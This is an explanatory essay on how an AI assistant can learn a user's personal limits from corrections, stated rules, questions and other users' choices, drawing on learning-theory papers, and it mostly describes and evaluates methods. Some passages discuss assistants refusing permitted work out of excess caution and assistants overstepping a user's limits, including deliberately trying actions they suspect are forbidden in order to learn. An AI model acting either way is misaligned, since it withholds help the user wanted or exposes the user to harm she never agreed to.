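*Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyses replies like "No, it renews". For each new case, the learner gives an answer and cites an earlier case that it considers similar. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the new case from the cited case. In the paper's example, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher replies that it is a fish because it lives in water. The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, so the reply is valid even though some mammals live in water too.

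Suppose Ruth makes an exception to her ban on private sellers for anything under $10. The protocol might then run as follows.

| Purchase | The assistant | Ruth | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer ink | (first case) | "Fine." | Allow everything |
| Used phone, $70 | buys it, citing the ink | "No, that's a private seller." | Refuse private sellers |
| Used novel, $6, private seller | declines, citing the phone | "That was fine, it's under $10." | Refuse private sellers at $10 or more |
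| Gym trial | buys it, citing the ink | "No, it renews." | Also refuse anything that renews |

The mistake bound comes from counting the features in the assistant's rules. Suppose all purchases fall into *m* groups, each with a single verdict, and any two groups with different verdicts can be separated by a single feature. Every mistake adds one feature, either by starting a new rule or by narrowing an old one. The assistant starts a rule only when no existing rule covers the case, and a rule always covers the whole group it was made for, so there is at most one rule per group. A rule starts with one feature and gains another only when it wrongly covers a case from a different group, and it never covers that group again. This can happen at most once for each of the other *m* − 1 groups, so each rule has at most *m* features, and the assistant makes at most *m*² mistakes.

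Ruth's purchases form four groups here (ordinary purchases, small private sales, larger private sales and renewals), so the bound is 16. Dasgupta and colleagues also give a variant for yes-or-no rules, which makes at most *m*(*k* + 1) mistakes when there are *m* forbidden groups, each defined by *k* features. Ruth has two forbidden groups that need at most two features each, so this variant lowers her bound to six.

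Neither bound depends on the number of features the assistant could consider. The limits for Halving and Winnow rise slowly as the list of features gets longer, because those algorithms have to find which of 100 features matter without being told. Here Ruth tells the assistant which features matter, and it never uses one she hasn't mentioned, so the list could be infinite. The assistant does have to recognize the feature in later cases, which is easy for "it renews" and much harder for "it looks like a scam".

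Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on a standard set of 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes. In the run they describe, it made 14 mistakes before classifying every animal correctly, even though a program picked the separating features at random. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) later proved, in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, that no method can do better than the order of *m*² in the general case.

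Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups and allow any set of possible teachers. They define a counterpart of the Littlestone dimension, using a tree that also branches on the case the learner cites, because the teacher's reply depends on it. The depth of the deepest such tree is again the best possible mistake bound. In one problem they construct, this dimension is 1, while the Littlestone dimension of the same problem without reasons is infinite. Ruth's heating limit illustrates how this can happen. When she said only "too cold" or "fine", the assistant had no finite mistake bound. If she says "that's below 18.37 degrees", it needs only one correction.

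A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018), where the original paper appeared, worried that this method seemed to leave the entire effort of building the model to the person giving the explanations. Ruth would have to give at most six replies of a few words each, on occasions when she is already objecting. That seems better than giving up to 17 refusals without reasons, but only if she can identify her reason.

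A more serious problem is that she may give the wrong reason, such as "too expensive" when what bothered her was the shop. Dasgupta and Sabato show that a learner that takes every reply at face value can end up creating more groups than there are features, just to accommodate exceptions to a simple rule. Their algorithm waits until it has heard the same reason several times before it narrows a rule. The algorithm in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) instead deletes any rule that grows too long, so it makes at most *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* mistakes with *m* groups when *k* replies are exceptions. With four groups and five exceptions, the limit is 32 mistakes, 20 of them due to the exceptions.

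Without the assumption about groups, a learner may have no way to cope with wrong reasons. When a learner gets only right-or-wrong verdicts, a finite Littlestone dimension ensures that its regret per case can shrink to zero, even if some verdicts are wrong. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a finite value of their dimension does not ensure this. Some problems that a learner could solve with few errors if every reason were correct become impossible to learn well when the teacher sometimes gives wrong ones. An assistant should therefore be readier to doubt Ruth's reasons than her verdicts.

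### Can one stated rule replace many corrections?

If Ruth states her whole rule accurately and the assistant applies it where she meant it to, the assistant should need no more corrections. Experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared people's own descriptions of what they wanted with what a model could learn by questioning them, a method it called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4, a leading model at the time, questioned participants for five minutes each about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which e-mail addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 made up examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about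 their preferences instead, and for the articles, two more groups labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method.

Questions led to better final predictions than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish the difference for the bread question. For the articles, open-ended questions were significantly better than either way of labelling examples. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

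For e-mail addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. This may have been chance, but some participants had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". If Ruth sets a cap of $80, she may likewise have forgotten about groceries, and a few test cases ("Would $95 for the weekly shop be all right?") could reveal the exception before it causes an error.

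Even an accurate rule can have an unclear scope. Suppose Ruth says "Don't email my boss." She may mean today, until some dispute is over, or for good. The ban may cover only e-mail or every kind of message, only her present boss or any future one too, and one subject or all subjects. Those choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 readings. By the halving argument, the assistant could make up to four more errors before it found the right reading, or it could identify it by asking at most five yes-or-no questions. Ruth's sentence still eliminates nearly all the rules the assistant might have considered, so it replaces many corrections, though not all.

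Language models tend to apply feedback too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLVF* with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, such as a request not to use emojis in e-mails to one's boss. They measured how much a small model, Mistral 7B, changed its behaviour where the feedback applied and where it didn't, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible change). The ideal result would be 1 where the feedback applied and 0 elsewhere.

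| Method | Change where the feedback applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, to be used only where relevant | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on generated examples | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Having the model reason first halved the unwanted change, but it also made the model ignore much of the feedback that did apply. The training method worked better because it taught the model where the feedback stopped applying. From a single sentence of feedback, GPT-4 generated requests that the feedback applied to and near misses that only looked related. For an instruction to answer certain Python questions with only code, one near miss was a question about C++ libraries. The model learned to change its answers when the feedback applied and to keep its old answers to near misses and unrelated requests. The near misses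 serve the same purpose as the $80 purchase in the two-example lesson, but the user doesn't have to think of them.

Mistral 7B is weak by current standards, but newer benchmarks show the same fault. *PairPref* (2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should affect the answer in only one. Models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs generated for the test. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls such overuse of personal information a central challenge for personalized agents, and one of its tests checks whether a system respects exceptions the user has stated.

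*PersEvalBench* (2026) includes a user who goes only to concerts by original artists, never tribute acts. It describes an error in which an assistant applies this rule to choosing a restaurant for the user's parents. Another user, a woman with severe social anxiety, needs private one-to-one appointments and has said she prefers female practitioners "if possible". The error in her case is to treat this mild preference as a boundary and make it the main criterion in an urgent search for a dermatologist.

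These benchmarks test preferences more than prohibitions, and the harm from applying a rule too broadly depends on whether the rule is a ban or a permission. If the assistant applies a ban too broadly, it withholds help that Ruth wanted, as when it refused to write to a letting agent because of her quarrel with her landlord. If it applies a permission too broadly, it does something she never agreed to. For example, after she let it give a courier her address, it could also put the address on a marketing form.

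Ruth can limit both errors by stating a rule together with a similar case that it doesn't cover. "Don't email my boss about the move, but the weekly rota is fine" is only a little longer than the ban alone, and it gives the assistant an example of what is forbidden and an example of what is allowed.

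## Limits the assistant can discover only by acting

Most of the mistake bounds so far assume that Ruth corrects the assistant both when it does something she forbids and when it refuses something she would have allowed. The halving algorithm relied on the second kind of correction when the assistant declined a $60 item and Ruth told it that $60 would have been fine. If she had said nothing, the assistant would still have had 99 possible caps on its list and would have declined the next $60 item too.

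Users often say nothing when an assistant is too cautious because they seldom see what it leaves undone. Ruth will notice if she asks for a lamp and the assistant won't buy it, but if it ignores a neighbour's message asking for her new phone number, she may never learn that anyone asked. When feedback arrives only after the assistant acts, Ruth corrects it for overstepping but not for being too cautious, so its excess caution can last indefinitely.

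### The apple-tasting model

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed one-sided feedback in 2000 under the name "apple tasting". A learner faces a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both errors, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. Raman and colleagues give spam filtering as an example. People rarely check messages that a filter has marked as spam, so the filter gets feedback only on the ones it lets through.

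For Ruth's assistant, tasting an apple means acting. Tasting a rotten apple is a false grant, and discarding a good one is a needless refusal. The model counts each as one error, but the assistant finds out only about the false grants. The model assumes that Ruth checks every action, so the assistant always knows whether what it did was acceptable.

### One ban or one permission

Suppose people keep asking when Ruth is free, and the assistant can answer from her calendar. If there is only one person she doesn't want to know, the assistant can answer everybody until she objects. It makes one error, and one-sided feedback doesn't add any more.

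If Ruth wants only one person to know, and new names can turn up without limit, the Littlestone dimension is still 1. With two-sided feedback, one error is again enough. With one-sided feedback, Ruth never tells the assistant that it should have answered someone, so it can find the right person only by answering people and waiting to see whether she objects, and nearly every attempt is a false grant.

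Raman and colleagues analyse a simple method for this case. The assistant counts how often it has refused each person, and after *r* refusals it answers that person's next request. Over *T* requests, it can refuse at most *T*/*r* people *r* times each, so it makes at most *T*/*r* false grants. It needlessly refuses the one permitted person at most *r* times. The sum *T*/*r* + *r* is smallest when *r* is the square root of *T*, and the full bound on errors is then 1 + 2√*T*. With 10,000 requests, the assistant answers anyone it has refused 100 times and makes at most 201 errors.

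*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) proves that no method can do much better. The proof can be illustrated with 100 people who each ask 100 times. There is about a two-thirds chance that one of them, chosen at random, is permitted, and otherwise none is. An assistant that refuses everybody makes 100 errors in the first case and none in the second, an average of about 66. An assistant that grants one request per person until it finds the permitted one makes about 50 errors in the first case and 100 in the second, which also averages about 66. Giving up partway through the list is worse than either. The best guarantee for 10,000 requests therefore lies between 66 and 201 errors, compared with one error for a single ban.

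The error rate does fall over time. The upper limit is about 2% of requests after 10,000 and 0.2% after a million.

Helmbold and colleagues give a more general method, in which the assistant runs an algorithm designed for two-sided feedback but overrides some of its refusals at random. Suppose that, with two-sided feedback, the algorithm would make at most *M*₊ false grants and *M*₋ needless refusals over *T* requests. If the assistant overrides each refusal with probability √(*M*₋/*T*), its expected number of errors is at most *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋). With one permitted person and 10,000 requests, the assistant would grant 1% of the requests it would otherwise refuse, and the limit would be 200 errors. With four permitted people, the limit would be 400, so it grows more slowly than the number of permissions.

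An assistant that breaks its own rules at random would be hard to trust. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that randomness isn't necessary, because a predictable method can learn from one-sided feedback any class it could learn from full feedback. Predictable learners can do worse than random ones, and Devale and colleagues describe the gap as √(log *T*).

Either way, the assistant learns by doing things it has reason to think are forbidden, and up to 100 strangers might find out when Ruth is away from home. The bounds don't reflect this harm because they weight a false grant and a needless refusal equally. If Ruth considers a false grant 25 times as bad, then by the same calculation, the assistant should wait for 500 refusals instead of 100. It then makes at most about 20 false grants but as many as 500 needless refusals.

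A simpler remedy is for the assistant to show Ruth a list of the requests it turned down. If she reads the list, the feedback is two-sided again, and one correction is enough to identify the permitted person.

### Three rates of growth

The number of errors is bounded if the list of possible rules is finite. Suppose Ruth has 50 contacts and only one may know when she is free. If the assistant answers each contact until she objects to that contact, it makes at most 49 false grants, however many requests arrive. With any finite list, the assistant can act whenever at least one remaining rule allows the action. It then never refuses needlessly, and each false grant removes at least one rule from the list.

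A fixed limit on errors can still be high. With 1,024 contacts, the limit is 1,023 errors, and counting refusals gives a better guarantee for the first 260,000 or so requests.

Raman and colleagues prove that when feedback is one-sided and some rule in the class fits all of the user's verdicts, only three rates of growth are possible. A number called the effective width determines which one applies.

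| Errors over *T* requests | Effective width | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | One ban among unboundedly many people; any finite class |
| Proportional to √*T* | Finite, 2 or more | One permission among unboundedly many people |
| Proportional to *T* | Infinite | A spending cap that can be any amount, including fractions of a cent |

Suppose Ruth gives full feedback again, but the assistant may make only a limited number of needless refusals. The effective width is one more than the smallest number of needless refusals that lets the assistant keep its false grants below some fixed number. With a single ban, it needs no needless refusals, so the width is 1. With a single permission, it needs one, because an assistant that may never refuse needlessly has to answer every new person who writes, so the width is 2. For a cap with no smallest unit, no number of needless refusals is enough.

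With full feedback, the only possible rates are the constant rate and the rate proportional to *T*. One-sided feedback adds a square-root rate between them, which applies to many simple permissions.

Bans lose their advantage if Ruth's verdicts are inconsistent. The proper measure is then regret. Raman and colleagues show that worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of *T* for every class with a finite, nonzero Littlestone dimension, whether the class describes one ban or one permission.

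### Choosing the order of cases

So far, the assistant has had to take requests as they came. Devale and colleagues let the learner see all *n* cases in advance and choose the order. Their examples are a shopper at a fruit stall and, more practically, a company that reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview first.

An assistant learning a spending cap can make far fewer errors if it chooses the order of purchases. When an opponent picks the prices and the cap can be any amount, the assistant may be wrong about a fixed share of purchases forever. If Ruth hands over her whole shopping list for the month, the assistant can buy the cheapest item first and work upwards. Its only error is then the first item above her cap, because her objection to that item rules out everything more expensive.

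Choosing the order of requests hardly helps for a single permission among unboundedly many people, because Ruth's reaction to one person gives the assistant almost no information about the others. The lower limit of 66 errors for 10,000 requests holds even when the assistant knows every request in advance.

The difference depends on how large a certain kind of set of cases can be. For a set of this kind, the class has a rule that forbids every case in the set and, for each case, a rule that allows that case and forbids the rest. For caps, such a set can have only one member, because a cap that allows a $70 item also allows a $50 item. For single permissions, the size has no limit. Devale and colleagues prove that if the size of these sets is limited, errors grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Errors stay constant if, in addition, a learner that chose its own order and had full feedback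 would make only a bounded number of errors. If the size is not limited, errors grow roughly as the square root of *n* when the VC dimension is finite, and in proportion to *n* when it is infinite.

An assistant can use this result whenever Ruth's limit falls on a natural scale, such as an amount of money. It should try small purchases before large ones, and share her availability for one afternoon before sharing it for the whole month. The result doesn't work for a list of unrelated names.

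### Saying "I don't know"

In the apple-tasting model, the learner gets information only by acting. Li and colleagues observe that acting therefore both requests information and predicts that the answer will be yes. Their "knows what it knows" model separates the two. The learner can say "I don't know" and receive the right answer without being charged an error, but any answer it gives must be right.

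The assistant asks the user only when the rules it still considers possible disagree. Each reply rules out at least one of them, so an assistant that starts with *N* rules asks at most *N* − 1 questions. For a long list, that limit is far higher than the maximum of log₂ *N* errors under halving.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one customer starts fights unless a particular peacemaker is also present. Suppose that one of ten relatives in Ruth's family similarly turns any group conversation into a quarrel unless a certain other relative is included, and the assistant knows neither name. If it treats every group as a separate case, it may need to ask about all of the roughly 1,000 possible groups. If it keeps a list of the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, it needs at most 89 questions. If it used the halving method on the same list, it would make at most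 six errors and ask no questions.

For some rules, the difference is much greater. Suppose Ruth has chosen some of 40 possible conditions, without telling the assistant which, and allows a purchase only if it meets all of them. An assistant that refuses whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 errors. By Li and colleagues' lower bound, an assistant that must never be wrong could need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, or about a million. When Ruth refuses a purchase, the assistant learns only that the purchase failed at least one condition, which often rules out very few of the possible rules.

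The 41 errors in this example are all needless refusals. The assistant learns from them only if Ruth tells it she would have allowed the purchase. With one-sided feedback, it would keep refusing.

Between these two extremes, Sayedi and colleagues allow the learner a fixed number of errors and ask how many questions it needs. Allowing even one error greatly reduces that number, for example when a cap has 1,024 possible values. This example assumes the worst possible order of prices.

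| Errors the assistant may make | Questions it may need |
|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1,023 |
| 1 | Up to 61 |
| 10 | 0 |

To get the result in the middle row, the assistant asks about a price only when more than 32 of the remaining caps would allow it and more than 32 would forbid it. Each reply removes at least 33 caps, so the assistant asks at most 30 of these questions. Otherwise, it follows the majority of the remaining caps without asking. If the majority is wrong, no more than 32 caps remain, and the assistant can find the right one with at most 31 more questions.

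This method also fails if nobody tells the assistant about its one error. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that earlier work on this trade-off assumed full feedback whether or not the learner abstained. The paper instead studies a learner that gets feedback only when it abstains, so each question both prevents an error and provides information. This better describes an assistant whose user answers questions but doesn't check its work. In a closely related problem, where the learner is penalized for each right answer it asks to see, the paper reports that questions and excess errors can't both grow more slowly than *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of requests. For 10,000 requests, that is on the order of 460 of each.

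The right balance between errors and questions depends on how bad each is. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the "knows what it knows" model as the special case in which an error carries an infinite penalty and a question a finite one. An infinite penalty makes little sense for headphones that Ruth can return, but it is a reasonable approximation for irreversible harm.

### Errors that cannot be undone

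If the assistant sends Ruth's passport number to a thief, her objection may prevent a second disclosure, but the thief still has the number. A mistake bound of one offers little protection in such a case, and neither does a low average error rate.

Plaut and colleagues built their model for errors of this kind. They call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe", however small. In each round, the assistant sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. If each action is 99.9% safe, an assistant has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a catastrophe.

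The assistant never sees these payoffs, because people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret in this model is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the assistant's. If Ruth is the mentor and is careless with her passport number, the assistant is guaranteed only to be almost as careful as she is. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes uses of AI where no reliably safe mentor is available.

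To handle a request without asking, the assistant needs a way to apply the mentor's answer about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the assistant does in one situation what the mentor would do in another, the loss of safety is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. The mentor's answer is therefore safe to reuse in very similar situations but is a poor guide in distant ones.

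Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. If the share of requests the assistant asks about shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case the assistant is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random and the assistant knows all of them in advance.

Suppose, for example, that each request is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help with the others. If *L* is 1, the risky action's chance of causing a catastrophe can be as high as 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, and 1 in 40,000 on average. A million requests arrive, spread evenly over the range, and the assistant asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored,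 so it has to guess on about 900,000 requests and gets half wrong. Each error carries little risk, but the chance of making 450,000 of them without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The sections in this example are like Ruth's 200 unrelated settings. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a more regular pattern. It applies if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

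Their algorithm gives every candidate rule a weight and lowers the weights of rules that conflict with the mentor's answers. For each request, it picks a rule at random according to these weights, and that rule recommends an action. The algorithm queries the mentor at random from time to time, which keeps the weights accurate and the errors few. It also queries the mentor when the request is far from every earlier one where the mentor chose the recommended action. Errors can therefore occur only on requests close to one where the mentor chose the same action, so local generalization limits the harm they do.

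As the total number of requests grows, both the regret and the share of requests that lead to a question go to zero. Total risk can be lower over a longer run because the algorithm takes the length of the run into account from the start. For a longer run, it uses a stricter test of similarity and asks more questions overall, though they make up a smaller share of the requests.

### What the assistant does next also matters

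In the first model, the assistant is judged only on safety and compared with the mentor in the same series of situations. In practice, one action can change every situation that follows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to this case and also requires the assistant to do its job well.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. An agent that can only experiment has no safe way to find out, but a mentor can show it the right action.

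Their measure of success also differs from many earlier ones. Suppose the assistant mistakenly gives notice on Ruth's flat and then handles the search for a new one perfectly. A measure that compares the assistant with Ruth only in the situations it reached would count everything after the notice as a success. Plaut and colleagues compare the assistant's results with what would have happened if Ruth had made all the decisions herself, including the one to stay.

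The average loss per step by this stricter measure provably goes to zero, as does the rate of questions. Any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe under the proof's assumptions also achieves this, so the assistant doesn't need a separate procedure for being useful.

The rate of questions can fall extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over *T* requests grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the assistant would ask questions about the following shares of a million requests.

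| Numbers describing each request | Share of requests that lead to a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, halving the rate would take about four million times as many requests. The assistant asks so often because it starts with no knowledge and needs the mentor's answers to cover the whole range of possible situations. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they expect that a set of examples at the start could reduce the number of questions considerably. Ruth's old e-mails and orders might serve as such a set.

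### When similar requests need different answers

These guarantees all depend on local generalization, an assumption that bounds the harm from reusing an answer. Some of Ruth's limits fit this assumption poorly. Her spending cap fits it, even though her verdict changes between $80 and $81, because an $81 purchase harms her hardly any more than an $80 one.

Ruth's passport is a harder case. Suppose she tells the assistant to enter the issuing country on a hotel form, and the next form requires the passport number. The two requests differ by a word or two, so a measure based on wording might put them 0.01 apart on a scale where unrelated requests are about 1 apart. If disclosing the number adds a 5% risk of identity theft, *L* has to be at least 5. A more similar pair of requests with the same difference in risk would require a larger *L*. The theory permits any finite value, but the bound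 on regret increases in proportion to *L*.

The algorithm isn't given *L*, so it can't compensate by being more careful. The 2025 version treats a request as familiar if it lies within *T*^(−1/(*n* + 1)) of a suitable earlier one. For a million requests described by ten numbers, that distance is about 0.28, far more than the 0.01 between the two forms. If the algorithm's current rule is to complete the form, it will usually send the passport number without asking.

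Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar pair from medicine, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single number might violate their assumption. They reply that a better description would represent the two spots as dissimilar, and that the agent doesn't need this description, only the ability to tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

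That ability is most of what Ruth's assistant lacks. To treat the second form as unfamiliar, it must already distinguish a country from a passport number, which her correction was supposed to teach it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on measuring distances perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is a major open problem. They also show that without this assumption or a replacement for it, the guarantee is impossible, even for rules with a finite VC dimension.

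Ruth can state the missing distinction when she approves the first form by saying, "The country is fine, but never the number." For irreversible actions she hasn't thought of, the assistant can ask every time, even when the request looks familiar. The rate of these questions would never fall, but few people are asked for their passport number more than a handful of times a year.

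## What other people's answers reveal about a new user

Of the 19 errors that Ruth's original limits could cause, twelve came from the twelve kinds of personal detail, which the assistant treated as unrelated settings. An assistant with many users could do better by learning from their answers. Suppose nearly all of them rank the twelve kinds in the same order, from a first name, which almost anybody will give out, to a medical record, which almost nobody will, and differ only in where they draw the line. If Ruth shares that order, the assistant only has to find her line. It can be in any of 13 places, and the halving algorithm finds it with at most three errors.

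### How much a shared pattern saves

The same reasoning applies to Ruth's 200 settings about who may see which document. Suppose two traits determine every answer, such as how private a person is about money and about family. Each person is then a point on a map, and each setting is a straight line that separates the people who would allow access from those who would forbid it. Two hundred lines divide the map into at most 20,101 regions, and everyone within a region gives the same 200 answers. The assistant can find Ruth's region with at most 14 errors.

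With *n* settings and *k* traits, the number of regions is at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*.

| Traits that determine the answers | Possible sets of 200 answers | Most errors with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 7 |
| 2 | 20,101 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,333,501 | 20 |
| 6 | about 85 billion | 36 |
| No pattern | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 |

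The assistant benefits only if it has already learned from other people where the lines are, and if Ruth fits the pattern. If she departs from it on up to three settings, there are more than a million possible sets of exceptions, and the ceiling for two traits rises from 14 errors to 34. The exceptions therefore add 20 errors to the ceiling, more than the 14 that the shared pattern accounts for.

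### A user as a short list of weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, applied this idea to the style of a language model's answers. Their method, PReF, assumes that each user has a reward function, which gives a number for how much that user likes response *y* to request *x*. The reward is a weighted sum of *J* functions that all users share:

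*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + λ₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + λ_Jφ_J(*x*, *y*)

Each φ scores the response on one quality, such as length or formality, and each λ is the weight this user puts on that quality. A negative weight means the user wants less of it. Since the φ functions are the same for everyone, a new user adds only *J* unknown weights.

Users pick one of two responses rather than scoring each. The method assumes that they pick *y*₁ over *y*₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))). Suppose there are two functions, detail and warmth, and Ruth's weights are −2 and 1. A draft that scores 0.5 on both has a reward of −0.5. A terser draft that scores −0.5 on detail and 0 on warmth has a reward of 1. The difference is 1.5, so she should choose the terser draft about 82% of the time.

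To find the shared functions, Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table of choices with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They fit a short list of numbers to each person and each pair, so that multiplying a person's list by a pair's list reproduces the choices as closely as possible. A neural network learns to compute a pair's list from its text. Many sets of functions fit the same table equally well, so a function may not match any quality that has a name, although GPT-4 could label some of them with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal".

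For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights change. At each step, the method asks the user to compare the pair of responses whose outcome it can predict least well, given the weights that are still plausible. It adds up the information from earlier answers in a matrix *H*, then picks the pair whose difference in scores, *d*, makes *d*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d* largest. Suppose Ruth has compared four pairs that differed by one point in detail and not at all in warmth, and each was close to a coin toss for her. If *H* starts at a typical small value of 0.1, it is now 1.1 for detail and still 0.1 for warmth, so the assistant is about three times as uncertain about warmth. It should next show her two drafts of equal length, one warm and one cool, which a language model can write to order.

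Shenfeld and colleagues found that 10 to 20 questions were enough to estimate a user's weights. Their method of choosing questions was as accurate after 15 answers as random questions were after more than 40. With simulated users, the personalized responses beat the unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the benefit came from the first five.

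Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one response was the default answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The shared functions came from 84 artificial users, played by a language model, who each had two traits from seven pairs of opposites. The researchers had to rely heavily on artificial users because few datasets contain many people's judgments of the same pair of responses. Functions learned from such crude characters still helped real people, which is encouraging.

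### What a weighted sum leaves out

The method describes tastes better than boundaries. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one quality outweighs a loss on any other. If Ruth's objection to sharing her passport number were one weight among six, a convenient enough booking could override it. A very large weight would prevent this, but the fitting procedure penalizes large weights to keep its estimates stable.

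Choices between two responses also show only relative preference. Adding the same number to the reward of every response leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so Ruth's choices show which of two drafts she prefers but not whether she would forbid both. To turn the reward into a boundary, the assistant would also need a cutoff, which it could learn only from answers of the form "allowed" or "not allowed".

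The weights also cannot express a limit unlike any held by earlier users, such as one about Ruth's brother-in-law, who does not figure in anyone else's answers. Because a user's weights are the same for every request, they can capture a rule such as "be brief with colleagues but chatty with my sister" only if one of the shared functions already combines style with recipient. Adding functions lets the method express more preferences but gives it more weights to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little further improvement beyond six functions.

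### Phone assistants that sorted users into profiles

Permission settings on phones are much closer to boundaries, and researchers were predicting them from other people's choices years before AI agents became common. Spice (2016), in *It's Automatic*, wrote that a typical phone user faced well over a hundred decisions. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, had found that a small number of privacy profiles could capture people's diverse preferences well. A profile is a set of recommended settings based on the choices of like-minded users. An assistant that uses profiles only has to find the one closest to the user, rather than map all of the user's boundaries. With eight profiles, three yes-or-no questions could be enough to find it.

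*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tried this with 72 people on their own Android phones. According to Spice, 49 of them had the assistant and 23 did not. The assistant asked a few questions about the apps on the person's phone, chose a profile and recommended settings. Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Adoption alone is weak evidence that the recommendations were right, since people often accept whatever a program suggests, but participants changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted after daily messages encouraged them to review their settings.

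In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured how many questions such an assistant would need. They asked each of 994 Android users whether six apps could access the user's contacts, location and calendar. Participants answered first without being told the purpose, then again for each of three purposes: making the app work, advertising, and anything else. The researchers grouped similar people into profiles and built a decision tree to assign a new person to one. The tree needed two to six questions on average, or three to seven if the model ignored purposes. A profile recommended a setting only if at least 80% of its members agreed on it. Otherwise, the phone would ask the user.

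Someone with 36 apps has 324 decisions to make if each app has three permissions and each permission has three purposes. Smullen and colleagues estimated how well different numbers of profiles would handle those decisions.

| Profiles | Questions to the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or 28 | about 30 | about 78% |
| 16 | about 40 | about 83% |
| 14 | about 45 | 85% |

The accuracy measure counts every question the phone asks as a correct result, on the assumption that users answer accurately. At 85% accuracy, about 49 of the 324 settings would still be wrong. With fewer profiles, the users in each group agree less often, so the phone asks more questions and makes fewer recommendations.

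With about 40 questions each, the model that took purposes into account reached 83% accuracy and the model without purposes reached 80%, even though the first had three times as many settings to cover. People who disagree about whether an app should have their location may agree once they know whether the app will use it to draw a map or to sell advertising. Describing the action more precisely can therefore reduce both errors and the number of questions needed.

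The profiles also drew on facts about the user, such as age, education and marital status, which turned out to be a strong predictor. Smullen and colleagues acknowledge that the user gives up some privacy this way to protect the rest. They also note that the study recorded what people said they would choose, which may differ from how they would set their phones.

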